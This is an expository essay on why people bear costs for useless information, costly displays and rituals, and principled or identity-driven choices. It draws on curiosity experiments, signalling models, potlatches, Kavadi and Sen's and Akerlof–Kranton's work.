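People might care about a lottery's result for many reasons, because it affects their own money. Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, used magic tricks instead. They showed 32 people short videos of tricks and asked how curious they were about the solution. A wheel of fortune then displayed the odds of a gamble. Participants who accepted the gamble improved their chances of seeing the solution afterwards if they won, but could expect more electric shock if they lost. In other rounds the prize was food, and the participants had not eaten for at least two hours.

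People accepted more gambles when they were more curious and when they found the food more tempting. To test whether curiosity had simply made them more optimistic, the team asked another 29 people to estimate their chances before deciding. Curiosity had no clear effect on the estimates. A further 61 people gambled inside a brain scanner, about half of them for the answers to trivia questions. They also took more risks when they were more curious, although this time the appeal of the food had a stronger effect.

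Lau and colleagues set the shocks at a level each person found uncomfortable but not painful, and in the end delivered none. But in the later experiments, 89 per cent of participants rated their expectation of a shock at three or more out of five, so most thought it at least fairly likely. Knowing the secret of a trick may also be useful, because people can show off with it.

In *When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023), forty people watched coin flips that won them different amounts, and could learn how much they had won each time only by accepting a painful burst of heat on the forearm. The winnings went into their total either way, and refusing the heat did not shorten the session. They accepted even the strongest heat, about 46°C on average, in nearly half of the trials. They accepted more pain when the prizes were larger on average and when the two possible prizes were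 further apart. Scores on a curiosity questionnaire did not predict who would accept the heat, and anxiety scores predicted it only at the lowest level of pain.

The best-known experiments of this kind offered participants no prize. Hsee and Ruan (2016) argue in *The Pandora Effect* that curious people will act to resolve uncertainty even when they expect the result to be bad. They left 54 students in a room with ten trick pens, supposedly from an earlier study, and said that the students could click them to pass the time. Some students saw five pens with red stickers, which gave a shock, and five with green stickers, which did not. Others saw ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some gave a shock. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, students with yellow-stickered pens clicked about five,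 while the others clicked about one green and two red.

The students with yellow pens might simply have needed more clicks to try both kinds. A second study, described in Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things*, addressed this by giving every student ten pens of each colour. The students clicked 42 per cent of the uncertain pens and 14 per cent of the others.

Uncertainty clearly made people click more, but it may not have made them accept many more shocks. If half the yellow pens gave shocks, five clicks would bring two or three, and the students who knew which pens gave shocks chose about two shocks anyway. A third study gives better evidence that uncertainty can lead people to do things that make them feel worse. Students could press 48 buttons, each of which played either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. They pressed about 39 when most buttons were unlabelled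 and 28 when most had labels, and those who pressed more felt worse afterwards.

In a related experiment, reported in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, people could give themselves no shock, a mild one, a strong one or one of random strength. They showed no clear preference for the random shock, and a large majority tried all four options. Many said afterwards that they had been curious, for instance about how the shocks would differ. This suggests that people may be as curious about a sensation they know is coming as about whether it will come, though the study was not a repeat of the pen experiment.

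### Why want useless news?

One explanation is that not knowing is unpleasant. The economists Russell Golman and George Loewenstein developed a version of this idea called information-gap theory. In this theory, an information gap is a question that someone is aware of but cannot answer. People want the answer more when the question seems more important and holds more of their attention.

Another explanation is that people enjoy looking forward to good things, so someone who learns early of a win has longer to savour it. But someone who learns early of a loss has longer to regret it. Let *f*(*p*) be how good it feels to wait with a probability *p* of winning. A person wants early news of an even gamble only if

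½ *f*(1) + ½ *f*(0) > *f*(½).

If the pleasure of waiting rises in proportion to the chance of winning, the two sides are equal and early news has no value. This explanation therefore works only if a sure win is disproportionately pleasant to wait for. The first explanation leads to the same inequality, because the discomfort of not knowing lowers *f*(½), so a simple lottery for a prize can't distinguish between the two explanations.

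Comparing curiosity about gains and losses can help show whether people seek information because they dislike uncertainty or because they want good news to savour. Dislike of uncertainty alone should make people equally curious about both, while a desire to savour good news should make them prefer to hear about gains. *Curiosity or savouring* reports three experiments that support both explanations. People were much more curious when uncertainty was higher, and they were more curious about gains than losses. In two of the three experiments, uncertainty increased curiosity about as much for losses as for gains. A drug trial, *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, also suggests that the preference for good news is separate from the dislike of uncertainty. People who took a placebo sought more information about gains than about losses, but people who took L-DOPA, a drug that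 enhances dopamine function, did not.

People want to hear about wins they have already missed, which savouring cannot explain. *Counterfactual curiosity* describes a game in which players pump up a balloon for points and lose the round's points if it bursts. Players will give something up to learn afterwards how far they could have pumped it. Most children of four and five will peek at a card they did not choose, especially after losing, and they look just as often whether or not they can play the round again.

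A simple dislike of uncertainty does not fully explain this behaviour either. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game with no reward, in which two buttons made a puppet appear in more or less predictable places. The monkeys shifted towards the button that produced a moderate amount of uncertainty. An animal that only wanted to avoid uncertainty would not choose to create it. It is also puzzling that, in *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, people were no happier about a lottery when they knew they would see the result, although the question they were asked may have directed their attention to the lottery rather than its outcome.

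People often choose a smaller set of useless facts over a larger one. In Clearer Thinking's *Report #9*, an independent replication of an earlier study, 609 people chose between three trivial facts and four different ones. Of those given a free choice, 44 per cent took the three, compared with 71 per cent of those first told they would learn the three. Clearer Thinking points out that three is 43 per cent of seven, so people choosing freely may have picked whichever set had the fact that most interested them. This fits information-gap theory fairly well, because one gripping question can matter more to someone than several less interesting ones.

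The zoologist Alex Kacelnik and his colleagues, who tested starlings, argue that a preference for early information would evolve because a wild bird can usually act on it. If a bird knows that its prey has escaped, it can give up the chase and look for something else.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one kind of prey takes a minute to catch and escapes half the time, and the bird can't tell in advance when it will. A second kind also takes a minute but escapes 80 per cent of the time, and the bird can tell within five seconds whether the chase is hopeless. If the bird drops the hopeless chases, it spends an average of 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 5 = 16 seconds per attempt, so it catches 0.75 of the second kind per minute, against 0.5 of the first. (This assumes that the next prey is close by. If finding it took more than about 13 seconds, the first kind would be better.)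 In the laboratory, the bird has to wait out the full minute even after it learns that no food is coming, so the second option yields only 0.2 per minute. A bird that still prefers the second option is following a rule that would have worked well in the wild.

This account does not compete with the other two, because it is an ultimate explanation and they are proximate ones. (Engineers reward some machines for similar reasons, and whether a better reasoner could replace a taste for news with calculation is a separate dispute. Both come up later.)

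### Why people sometimes refuse to know

Most people with a parent who had Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disorder, never take the genetic test that would tell them whether they will develop it. The result could help them plan, so by Good's theorem, refusing the test makes sense only if learning the result is in some way bad in itself.

A simple dislike of uncertainty can't explain why people refuse the test. Anticipation easily can, because a bad result would mean years of dread. Golman and Loewenstein's theory can also explain the refusal. In their account, a bad answer forces people to think about something painful, so they may choose not to find out if they can keep their minds off the question. But a theory that allows for both curiosity and avoidance is hard to refute unless researchers separately measure how much attention people give the question.

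Kacelnik's account fits the refusal of information least well. Bad news is what helps a hunting bird, since good news only confirms that it should carry on. An animal that applied its rule for finding food everywhere would therefore welcome bad news. The poor fit may only mean that such a rule has little to do with how people face a fatal disease.

Curiosity and avoidance can exist in the same person. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found that a few participants preferred not to get early news, but even they generally valued it more when it would resolve more uncertainty. Individuals also differ in what drives them. In *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand*, two identically trained monkeys both responded to uncertainty and to the prospect of reward, but one gave more weight to uncertainty and the other to reward.

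This complicates the claim that curiosity is a final motive. Someone who pays to end the discomfort of not knowing wants the news as a means to comfort, and someone who pays for a longer, happier wait wants it as a means to pleasure. Neither expects a material return, but neither wants knowledge for its own sake. The treasure hunter may have paid the extra 4 for relief. However, the students who pressed the most buttons felt worse afterwards, which counts against comfort as their motive, though they may have sought it and failed.

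### From a few cents to billions of euros

The sums in these experiments are small. The players who would give up a cent for news earned an average of $9.29 for the whole session, and someone who gives up one cent out of six might not give up a sixth of a salary. In Melbourne, demand fell steeply as the price rose from zero to five cents.

Small sums still matter to large projects because many people share the cost. The collider's 13.5 billion euros comes to about 27 euros for each of the roughly 500 million inhabitants of CERN's member states, or less than one euro a year over 33 years. The surveys of the collider's existence value asked people about amounts of this size, but nobody had to pay. The experiments make those answers more believable because they show people giving up real money for information they cannot use.

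Physics results differ from the information in most of these experiments, which concerns a reward that the person or animal is about to receive. Nobody has that kind of personal stake in the mass of a particle. The experiments with magic tricks and trivia questions are closer to physics, but the participants accepted a risk of discomfort instead of paying money. They also expected an answer the same day, whereas taxpayers wait decades for results that many of them will never follow.

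Hsee has suggested that the Pandora effect may extend to research on the human genome and weapons of mass destruction. In Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, he asks whether people might pursue such work just to satisfy their curiosity, without enough attention to the risks. One of his experiments with Ruan gives some reason to doubt this. People could click on blurred pictures to reveal unpleasant insects, and they clicked less if they first had to predict how they would feel. Governments usually require some kind of forecast before they fund a laboratory. Making even a poor forecast gives them a chance to reconsider, which the students in the pen experiment did not have.

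## Why do people bear the costs of display, ritual and religion?

Most explanations of costly display and ritual start from the idea that other people are watching, and that what someone spends or endures convinces them of something they would otherwise doubt. Curiosity does not explain why Kennedy backed Apollo, since he wanted prestige from it more than knowledge, or why a worshipper walks over hot coals every year, since someone who does so can have little left to learn about them.

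### When a display is convincing

Suppose a chief wants his neighbours to think he is strong, so that they ally with him instead of attacking. Being thought strong is worth 20 to any chief. He can't just tell them he is strong, because a weak chief would say the same. But a large monument takes workers, food and organisation, which means a loss of 10 for a strong chief and 30 for a weak one.

If the neighbours assume that builders are strong and everyone else is weak, a strong chief gains 20 − 10 = 10 by building, while a weak chief would lose 30 − 20 = 10. Only the strong build, so the neighbours are right. This works because the benefit lies between the two costs:

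C(strong) < B < C(weak).

A high cost alone does not make a display believable. If the monument cost every chief 10, weak chiefs would build too, and the neighbours could not tell them from strong ones. If it cost every chief 30, nobody would build.

A display can also work when everyone pays the same price but some people get more out of it. Brusse, Handfield and Zollman (2022), in *Explaining costly religious practices*, use the example of a church collection. The congregation's good opinion is worth more to people who want to go on living by its rules. Someone who values that opinion at 20 will give 15, and someone who values it at 10 will not. In general, the people with the quality on display must gain overall and the others must lose:

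B(strong) − C(strong) > 0 > B(weak) − C(weak).

The custom of building may not benefit even the strong chiefs. Suppose half the chiefs are strong. Before anyone builds, the neighbours treat each chief as having an even chance of being strong, which is worth 10 to him. Once monuments become customary, a strong chief gets 20 and pays 10, so he is no better off than before, and a weak chief drops from 10 to 0. No strong chief can stop building on his own, because his neighbours would then take him for a weak one. The neighbours do gain, since they choose their allies better. (If they could inspect his granaries instead, that might tell them as much for less, a possibility that comes up later with competition.)

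The monument's material return depends on what the 20 consists of. If it is grain sent by allies, building is an investment. If it is just the chief's enjoyment of being admired, he has given up 10 in resources for something he wants for its own sake. The sums are the same in both cases, so we can't infer the motive for a display from the fact that it fits the model. The same is true of cathedrals and the Apollo program.

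### Does a display have to be wasteful?

*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces the history of this idea. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that rich people win esteem by squandering time and money in public, which he called conspicuous consumption. In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence modelled how job applicants convince employers of their ability. A demanding degree can convince employers even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as weaker applicants find it harder to get.

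The biologist Amotz Zahavi applied similar reasoning to animals in 1975. He proposed that a peacock's tail is a handicap that shows the male's quality because it makes survival harder. He later claimed that all reliable signals have to be costly, a claim that became known as the handicap principle. Many biologists doubted it until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he said vindicated Zahavi.

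Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model supports a different idea from Zahavi's, which was that waste itself makes signals honest and that a special kind of selection favours it. In Grafen's model, which is almost identical to Spence's, males match their displays to their own quality, and a bigger display harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Selection in this model favours efficient displays, and males signal despite the harm.

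If the cost of the chief's monument rises in proportion to its size, a monument two-thirds as big costs a strong chief about 6.7 and a weak chief 20, which is enough to cancel the weak chief's gain. Anything much bigger costs the strong chief more without making him more believable.

A monument that cost strong chiefs nothing and weak chiefs 30 would be just as convincing. Brusse and colleagues give the example of a tattoo that marks group membership. It may cost a loyal member almost nothing, but could get him killed if he tried to join a rival group. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove that an honest signal can have any cost at equilibrium, the state in which nobody gains by changing what they do. The signal can even benefit the sender regardless of how others respond. Cheating has to carry a high cost,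 but nobody bears that cost when everyone signals honestly.

Real signals may also be only partly honest. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) simulated the evolution of signals and found that partly honest signals were far more likely to evolve than fully honest handicaps.

The model therefore doesn't explain why so many displays are useless. Penn and Számadó point out that Veblen never explained why the rich don't show off with useful things that the poor can't afford. Suppose our chief could dig a canal that costs the same as the monument but also brings in a harvest worth 15. A weak chief would gain 15 + 20 − 30 = 5 by digging one, so the canal would not show who was strong. But a strong chief could dig a canal twice as long. If that doubled both the costs and the harvest, a weak chief would lose 10 by copying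 him, while the strong chief would gain 30, three times what he gains from the monument.

Some writers think the audience for useless displays is potential mates. *The Peacock Fallacy* (2021) reviews the theory that art evolved to advertise good genes, and argues that prestige explains art better, as Veblen thought. Good hunters in foraging societies, for instance, have high status and often father more children. If they had better genes, their children should also be much more likely to survive, but they aren't.

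Koliofotis (2021), in *Sexual selection of conspicuous consumption*, distinguishes spending a lot of money from losing biological fitness. Buying an expensive watch, for example, does not shorten a man's life. Koliofotis suggests that people may buy such things because they have learned to do so by watching others.

### Destroying wealth at a potlatch

The best-known displays of pure destruction were at potlatches, the ceremonial feasts of the Kwakwaka'wakw and other peoples of North America's north-west coast. A chief held a potlatch to mark an event such as a marriage, a death or the inheritance of a title, and gave his guests blankets, canoes and food for witnessing it. In the nineteenth century some hosts also burned large amounts of fish oil, and broke engraved copper sheets worth thousands of blankets or threw the sheets into the sea. A rival who could not match the loss was humiliated.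 The Canadian government considered the custom ruinous and banned it from 1885 to 1951.

Potlatch hosts gave away much more than they destroyed. The anthropologist Franz Boas described the gifts as loans that guests had to repay with interest, although later scholars doubted that the system worked so neatly. If gifts did tend to be repaid, a poor chief could have borrowed blankets, given them away and waited for repayment. Throwing a ceremonial copper plate into the sea was better evidence of wealth, because nobody would repay it.

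Rivalry can also push the losses above the value of the prize. Suppose two chiefs compete for a rank worth 20, and each has already destroyed goods worth 15. A chief who gives up now loses 15, but if he destroys another 6 and wins, he loses only 1 overall. His rival can reason the same way, so both may keep going long after either can hope to gain.

The most destructive potlatches may not have been typical. Trade with Europeans had brought the Kwakwaka'wakw new wealth while epidemics were killing the heirs to many titles, so more people could afford to compete for a larger number of vacant ranks.

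### Sacrifice as a filter

In the early 1990s the economist Laurence Iannaccone proposed that strict churches make otherwise pointless demands to keep out free riders, people who enjoy what a group provides without contributing. These demands work even if nobody draws conclusions about anyone else from them, because uncommitted people stay away.

Suppose a group shares everything its members produce equally. A committed member does work worth 30 to the group at a cost to himself of 5, and a half-hearted member does nothing. If half the members are half-hearted, everyone's share is 15, which leaves the committed with 10. The group then bans outside jobs and friendships. The ban costs committed members 10, because they already spent most of their time in the group, but it costs the half-hearted 35. Even a full share of 30 would not make up for that, so they leave. The committed now get 30 −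 5 − 10 = 15 each, which is 5 more than before, although the ban itself produces nothing.

Iannaccone thought such bans had another effect too. Members who can't spend their time and money elsewhere put more of both into the group.

Religious demands can be heavy. Northover, Quillien and colleagues (2024), in *Religious signaling and prosociality*, mention Salafi Muslim women in London who struggled to pay for university because their religion forbade borrowing at interest. Other demands put people's reputations at risk. In villages in South India, worshippers thank a goddess by walking over hot coals or smashing coconuts. If a walker falls or a coconut fails to break, neighbours may conclude that the goddess has rejected the worshipper as immoral. Someone who expects no favours from the goddess has little reason to run that risk.

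### Communes and pilgrims

Members of a commune share work, so they have many chances to free-ride. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected historical data on the rituals and restrictions that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but secular communes that demanded more did not. Iannaccone's filter does not obviously predict this difference, since a ban on alcohol should put off half-hearted socialists as much as half-hearted Christians.

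*Religious costly signal induces more trustworthiness than secular costly signal* (Chvaja, Chinchilla and colleagues, 2023) offers possible reasons why the religious signal has the stronger effect. One is that nobody can check what a god wants, whereas members of a secular commune can ask what a rule is for and drop it if they get no good answer. Believers may also behave better because they think a god is watching and will punish them.

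The historical data can't show that strict rules made communes last longer. Devoted members might have accepted strict rules but would have stayed together without them, and communes that lasted longer had more time to add rules.

Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after controlling for other factors. Survival depended instead on the commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land. However, they compared religious communes with secular ones, so their result casts more doubt on the benefits of religion in general than on the benefits of strict demands.

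Other evidence also suggests that costly demands benefit secular groups less than religious ones. American fraternities have demanding initiations, but in a study cited by Chvaja and colleagues, their members cooperated no more in an economic game than members of social clubs with easy initiations.

Chvaja's team compared the same effort in religious and secular settings using the pilgrimage to Santiago de Compostela in Spain, which many people walk for secular reasons. In one experiment, 473 Spaniards rated the trustworthiness of people who had supposedly written Facebook posts. Some posts described walking 115 kilometres in four days and others 800 kilometres in 35 days, either for God or as a personal challenge. Across this and two similar experiments, people trusted pilgrims more than non-pilgrims and long-distance pilgrims more than short-distance ones, and both effects were stronger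 when the walk was religious. The stronger effects may be partly due to who was judging, because the team showed the religious posts to Christians and the secular posts to non-believers.

For the signalling theory to hold, devout people must also deserve the trust they receive. *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action* lists several field studies in which they deserved it. In two South Indian villages, for example, people who worshipped regularly and in public were more likely both to be asked for help and to give it. But Northover and colleagues, who reviewed the wider literature, found the evidence unclear on whether religious people are more trustworthy or generous, although others often think they are.

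### Pain and generosity

Every year Tamil Hindus in Mauritius celebrate Thaipusam, a festival honouring the god Murugan. Some perform the Kavadi ritual. They pierce their skin with needles and skewers, carry heavy portable altars and drag carts by hooks in their flesh for more than four hours, then climb barefoot to a temple. In *Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality*, Xygalatas, Mitkidis and colleagues (2013) compared men who had done this with men who had walked beside them and men who had attended a session of prayer and singing.

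According to UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals*, each man received ten 20-rupee coins for filling in a questionnaire, roughly two days' wages for an unskilled worker. He could then make an anonymous donation. Patheos' *Extreme rituals promote prosociality* (2014) reports that both the performers and the observers who walked with them gave more to the temple than the men who had prayed. Performers and observers who reported more pain also gave more.

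The donations were anonymous, so the men had little reason to give for show. But they had chosen which ritual to attend, and generous men may be more willing to suffer for Murugan. The sample was also small, with 86 men, only 19 of whom had performed the painful ritual, Kavadi, according to Aarhus University's *IMC Researchers Published in Psychological Science*. The observers also gave generously, which shows that a man did not have to suffer that day to give more, though many observers were relatives of the performers and had done Kavadi in the past.

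*The effects of extreme rituals on moral behavior* reports a later field experiment that used a die-rolling task to measure honesty. Extreme rituals made observers behave more honestly but had no such effect on performers.

Laboratory experiments can assign people to pain at random, but their results conflict. In 2014 Brock Bastian and his colleagues reported that, in an experiment with 62 participants, people who had done painful tasks together cooperated more in an economic game afterwards. Prochazka and colleagues (2022), in *Pain as Social Glue*, repeated the experiment with 153 students in the Czech Republic and 158 in Slovakia, and found no relevant effect. FORRT's *Pain as Social Glue*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, also lists a successful replication from 2020. At best, shared pain makes strangers cooperate more only in some circumstances. These experiments do not settle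 how shared pain affects worshippers, who already know each other and believe that the pain has a purpose.

### Actions that make beliefs credible

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed another way costly acts could persuade people. If a woman says a wild mushroom is safe, her listeners have more reason to believe her after she has eaten one. Henrich calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays. Eating the mushroom seems to carry little risk to someone who thinks it is safe, but would be very risky for someone who was lying.

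Brusse and colleagues use the church collection again to show how Henrich's account differs from signalling. On the signalling account, people who see a woman give generously conclude that she is committed to the congregation, and treat her better. On Henrich's account, they conclude that she believes God rewards giving, and become more likely to believe it themselves. Once they believe it, they have a reason to give too, and their gifts help persuade others. Signalling could keep the collection going even if nobody in the church believed in God, whereas Henrich's account depends on belief.

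Both processes can operate at once. Brusse and colleagues mention a field study in Indonesia whose results fitted both accounts. It examined how people see religious leaders who follow strict prohibitions.

In Henrich's account, a belief can spread when people see others make sacrifices for it. This can happen even if the belief is false or harmful, or the practice benefits no one.

### Copying acts without a visible purpose

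*Mourning ritual participation, subjective well-being and prosocial behaviour among the Luhya people* describes rituals as structured, repeated and often non-instrumental actions. A priest who walks round an altar three times may hope for rain, but he can't say what the third circuit adds to the first two, whereas a cook can explain that she stirs a sauce to stop it burning.

A ritual may show devotion better if it has no visible purpose. Devotion is a motive, and an act is poor evidence of one motive if people might do it for another. Fasting, for example, is less convincing evidence of devotion in someone who wants to lose weight. An act can show an ability whatever the motive, so a canal can show that a chief is strong even though it is useful.

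Research on imitation helps explain how such acts survive from one generation to the next. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a box. Some of the steps did nothing, which was obvious if the box was transparent. With the transparent box, the chimpanzees tended to skip the useless steps, but the children usually copied them, which psychologists call over-imitation.

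Copying every step can be sensible for people who can't tell which steps matter. Some Amazonian peoples spend days grating, soaking and cooking bitter manioc to remove the cyanide. A cook who skipped a step she judged unnecessary could slowly poison her family and notice nothing wrong for years.

Children don't copy everything with equal care, however. Cristine Legare, Harvey Whitehouse and their colleagues distinguish between an instrumental stance, in which people look for what an action achieves, and a ritual stance, in which they assume that it is simply the way things are done. Their experiments suggest that children copy a sequence more exactly when it leaves the objects where they started, so that it has no apparent result, and when an adult presents it as a convention. An act that nobody can explain is also one that nobody can easily improve, which may keep a ritual stable. (Whether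 artificial agents might keep to arbitrary rules comes up later.)

Over-imitation explains painful rituals less well than harmless ones. A child who copies an unnecessary tap on a box loses only a second or two, but a man who pushes a skewer through his cheeks has a strong reason to question whether that step is necessary.

### What do the participants want?

If costly rituals help people win trust, participants might perform them for that reason. In *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*, Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues (2025) asked 369 Tamils and Christians to imagine taking part in either the Kavadi ritual or a hard hike with a heavy backpack. The Tamils most often listed closeness to God and purification as benefits of Kavadi. When asked about specific benefits, their most common answers were that it would "certainly" help with money problems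 but was only "a little bit likely" to make others trust them more.

The study also helps to explain why free riders don't perform Kavadi to win the community's trust. In *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, the anthropologist Richard Sosis suggested that believers can bear the short-term burdens of ritual because they see them as lighter than outsiders do. The results supported him only in part, since Tamils expected less pain and effort than Christians did but expected to spend more money. The team thinks the Tamils may have played down the pain because showing it during Kavadi is a sign of insincerity.

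Tamils expected more benefits than Christians did. This is consistent with the signalling model, because committed people can gain from a display that would leave everyone else worse off. The team had also expected believers to think that a harder ordeal would bring greater rewards, but most did not.

Many participants have an instrumental motive, though winning trust may play little part in it. Some make a vow to Murugan in return for help with a problem. A man who carries an altar so that the god will rescue his business expects a material return. Others perform Kavadi out of gratitude for help already received, which is harder to describe as a means to anything. People may also want closeness to God for its own sake. However, the researchers asked people to list benefits, which probably encouraged them to describe the ritual as a means even if they valued it as an end.

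Some participants may also want status. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research sheds light on how social hierarchies influence extreme collective*, wealthier men build larger altars, while men who can't afford large altars show their devotion by enduring more piercings. The men with the most piercings tended to report the greatest improvements in health and well-being, so the ritual may also bring them some relief. *Effects of extreme ritual practices on psychophysiological well-being* lists injury and infection among the risks.

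Seeking status too openly can backfire. Northover and colleagues describe American Evangelical Christians who judge the sincerity of one another's prayers and may think that someone showing too much emotion is faking it. A person who simply wants to pray is less likely to overdo the emotion than one who is calculating its effect. Worshippers may gain more trust when they aren't trying to, much as Bostrom's agent does better by coming to value keeping its word.

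As with curiosity, a benefit to the group may explain why a ritual has lasted, even if no one performs it for that reason. But some sacrifices ruin the people who make them. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a teenage Xhosa girl in southern Africa, said that spirits had told her people to kill their cattle and destroy their grain, and that the dead would then rise and bring new herds. The Xhosa had lost much of their land in wars with the British, and a lung disease was already killing their cattle. Their king, Sarhili, killed some of his own animals, which persuaded many others to follow, much as Henrich's account would predict. When the dead failed to appear, believers blamed the people who had refused to take part and kept killing their cattle.

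Historians estimate that the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle and that about 40,000 people starved. The survivors had proved their devotion, but many had to leave and work for the colonists. Those who believed Nongqawuse's prophecy had killed their cattle expecting to receive more in return.

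## Can it be rational to act from identity or principle?

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who can't find work and has a family to support. A colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the job will then go to another chemist, who has no such scruples and will push the research along faster. By refusing, George gives up a salary and probably brings the weapons closer, and unlike the Xhosa, he expects nothing in return.

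If being rational means getting the best results, George is making a mistake. Several social scientists and philosophers have described actions like his in ways that do not make them mistakes, but some of these descriptions fit the usual theory of rational choice much better than others.

### Acting against one's own welfare

In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922, the German sociologist Max Weber described two kinds of rational action. An instrumentally rational person compares goals, means and side effects. A value-rational person acts from a conscious belief that some kind of conduct is right, beautiful or commanded by God, whatever its chances of success. Weber distinguished both from acting out of habit or emotion. George's refusal is value-rational if he has thought about what his opposition to the weapons requires of him. Weber conceded that value-rational conduct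 always looks irrational from the instrumental point of view, and that the more absolute the value is, the more irrational the conduct looks.

Amartya Sen focused on how acting from identity or principle affects a person's own welfare. If hearing about torture makes you ill and you campaign against it, you are acting from what Sen called sympathy, and success would make you feel better. If hearing about torture does not make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to act against it, you are acting from commitment. Someone who acts from commitment may knowingly choose an option that leaves them worse off than an available alternative.

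Sen illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when the second takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken, and when the first says the small one, points out that he has it. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he likes to see his friend enjoy the large one, he has lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of politeness while wanting the large one.

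Peacock (2019) points out in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that commitment threatens orthodox economic theory more than sympathy does, because economists can accommodate sympathy fairly easily by counting other people's happiness among the things that affect a person's own. Economists often use a single ranking both to predict what a person will choose and to measure how well off the person is. But according to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen thought that choice could be a compromise between several considerations, of which welfare is only one. In *Rational fools*, he says there is little merit in debating the proper definition of "rational", because his target is the assumption that people pursue their own interest in every act.

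The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen start from rules instead of welfare. In *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (March and Olsen, 1998), they describe one school of thought that explains action by its expected consequences and people's existing preferences. They contrast this with a logic of appropriateness, in which a person asks what kind of situation this is, who they are, and what someone like them should do in it. People follow the rules of a role or an identity because they see them as "natural, rightful, expected, and legitimate", as Olsen and March (2004) put it in *The logic of appropriateness*. A judge who disqualifies herself from her cousin's trial may never consider whether she would have been fair. (Whether language models follow rules in this way comes up later.)

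A judge can do what the role requires without strong conviction, so appropriate conduct need not be value-rational in Weber's sense. It need not involve commitment in Sen's sense either, since many people are comfortable doing what their role requires.

### Adding identity to the sums

The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton kept the usual theory and added a term to it. In *Economics and Identity* (Akerlof and Kranton, 2000), a person *j* has the utility function

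*U*ⱼ = *U*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ, *a*₋ⱼ, *I*ⱼ),

where *a*ⱼ stands for the person's own actions, *a*₋ⱼ for other people's actions, and *I*ⱼ for the person's identity or self-image. Identity in turn depends on several things:

*I*ⱼ = *I*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ, *a*₋ⱼ; *c*ⱼ, *ε*ⱼ, *P*).

Here *c*ⱼ is the set of social categories to which *j* assigns herself and others, *ε*ⱼ is her characteristics, and *P* is the set of prescriptions for how people in each category should look and behave. Identity utility is the gain or loss a person feels from acting consistently or inconsistently with who they think they are.

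Suppose the laboratory job would be worth 20 more to George than staying unemployed, but taking it would lower his identity utility by 30 because he thinks of himself as a man who does not make weapons.

| | Material gain | Identity utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 20 | −30 | −10 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

George refuses the job only because of the identity term. Even with that term, he would accept if the job were worth more than 30.

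Other people can enforce an identity too. Suppose taking the job would reduce George's identity utility by only 15, so that he would gain 5 overall. His pacifist friends may feel that he has betrayed what they stand for, and shun him. Akerlof and Kranton assume they will do this if they lose less by shunning him than they lost from the damage to their self-image. If being without friends lowers George's utility by 10, he ends up 5 worse off than if he had refused. An outsider who sees only the refusal can't tell whether George was obeying his conscience or worrying about his friends.

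Some experiments suggest that people care about identity even when nobody can punish them. Akerlof and Kranton cite studies in which psychologists randomly divided people into groups with arbitrary labels, such as odd and even. People gave more to those with the same label, even though their choices were anonymous and did not affect their own earnings. In another experiment, at the University of Michigan, an accomplice bumped into men in a corridor and insulted them. Insulted Southerners thought of more aggressive words afterwards than insulted Northerners did, and were more likely to fear that the experimenter thought them unmanly. They would probably never meet the experimenter again, so Akerlof and Kranton conclude that the insult had damaged their sense of themselves. But the Southerners may have kept habits from a place where ignoring an insult was dangerous.

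Akerlof and Kranton also telephoned 70 households in Fremont, California, and told them a story about a carpenter who taunts his first female colleague. They suggested that he felt less masculine with a woman doing his job, and separately that he was afraid he could no longer joke with his friends. In each case, 84 per cent of respondents called the suggestion at least somewhat likely. The survey measured what people believe about such men, so it is weak evidence about the men themselves.

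Akerlof and Kranton's model does not quite capture what Sen means by commitment. They describe the loss of identity as anxiety and discomfort, so their George refuses the job to avoid feeling bad. Sen's George might refuse even if he expected to feel fine either way. We can still write down a loss of 30 for him, but it then measures how much his principle counts in his choice, not how he would feel.

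### Acting to find out who you are

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole suggested another reason for George to refuse. In *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), they assume that people are unsure of their own values and infer them from what they have done. George knows today how strongly he feels about weapons, but in ten years he may remember only whether he took the job, so refusing it now would give him evidence later of how he felt.

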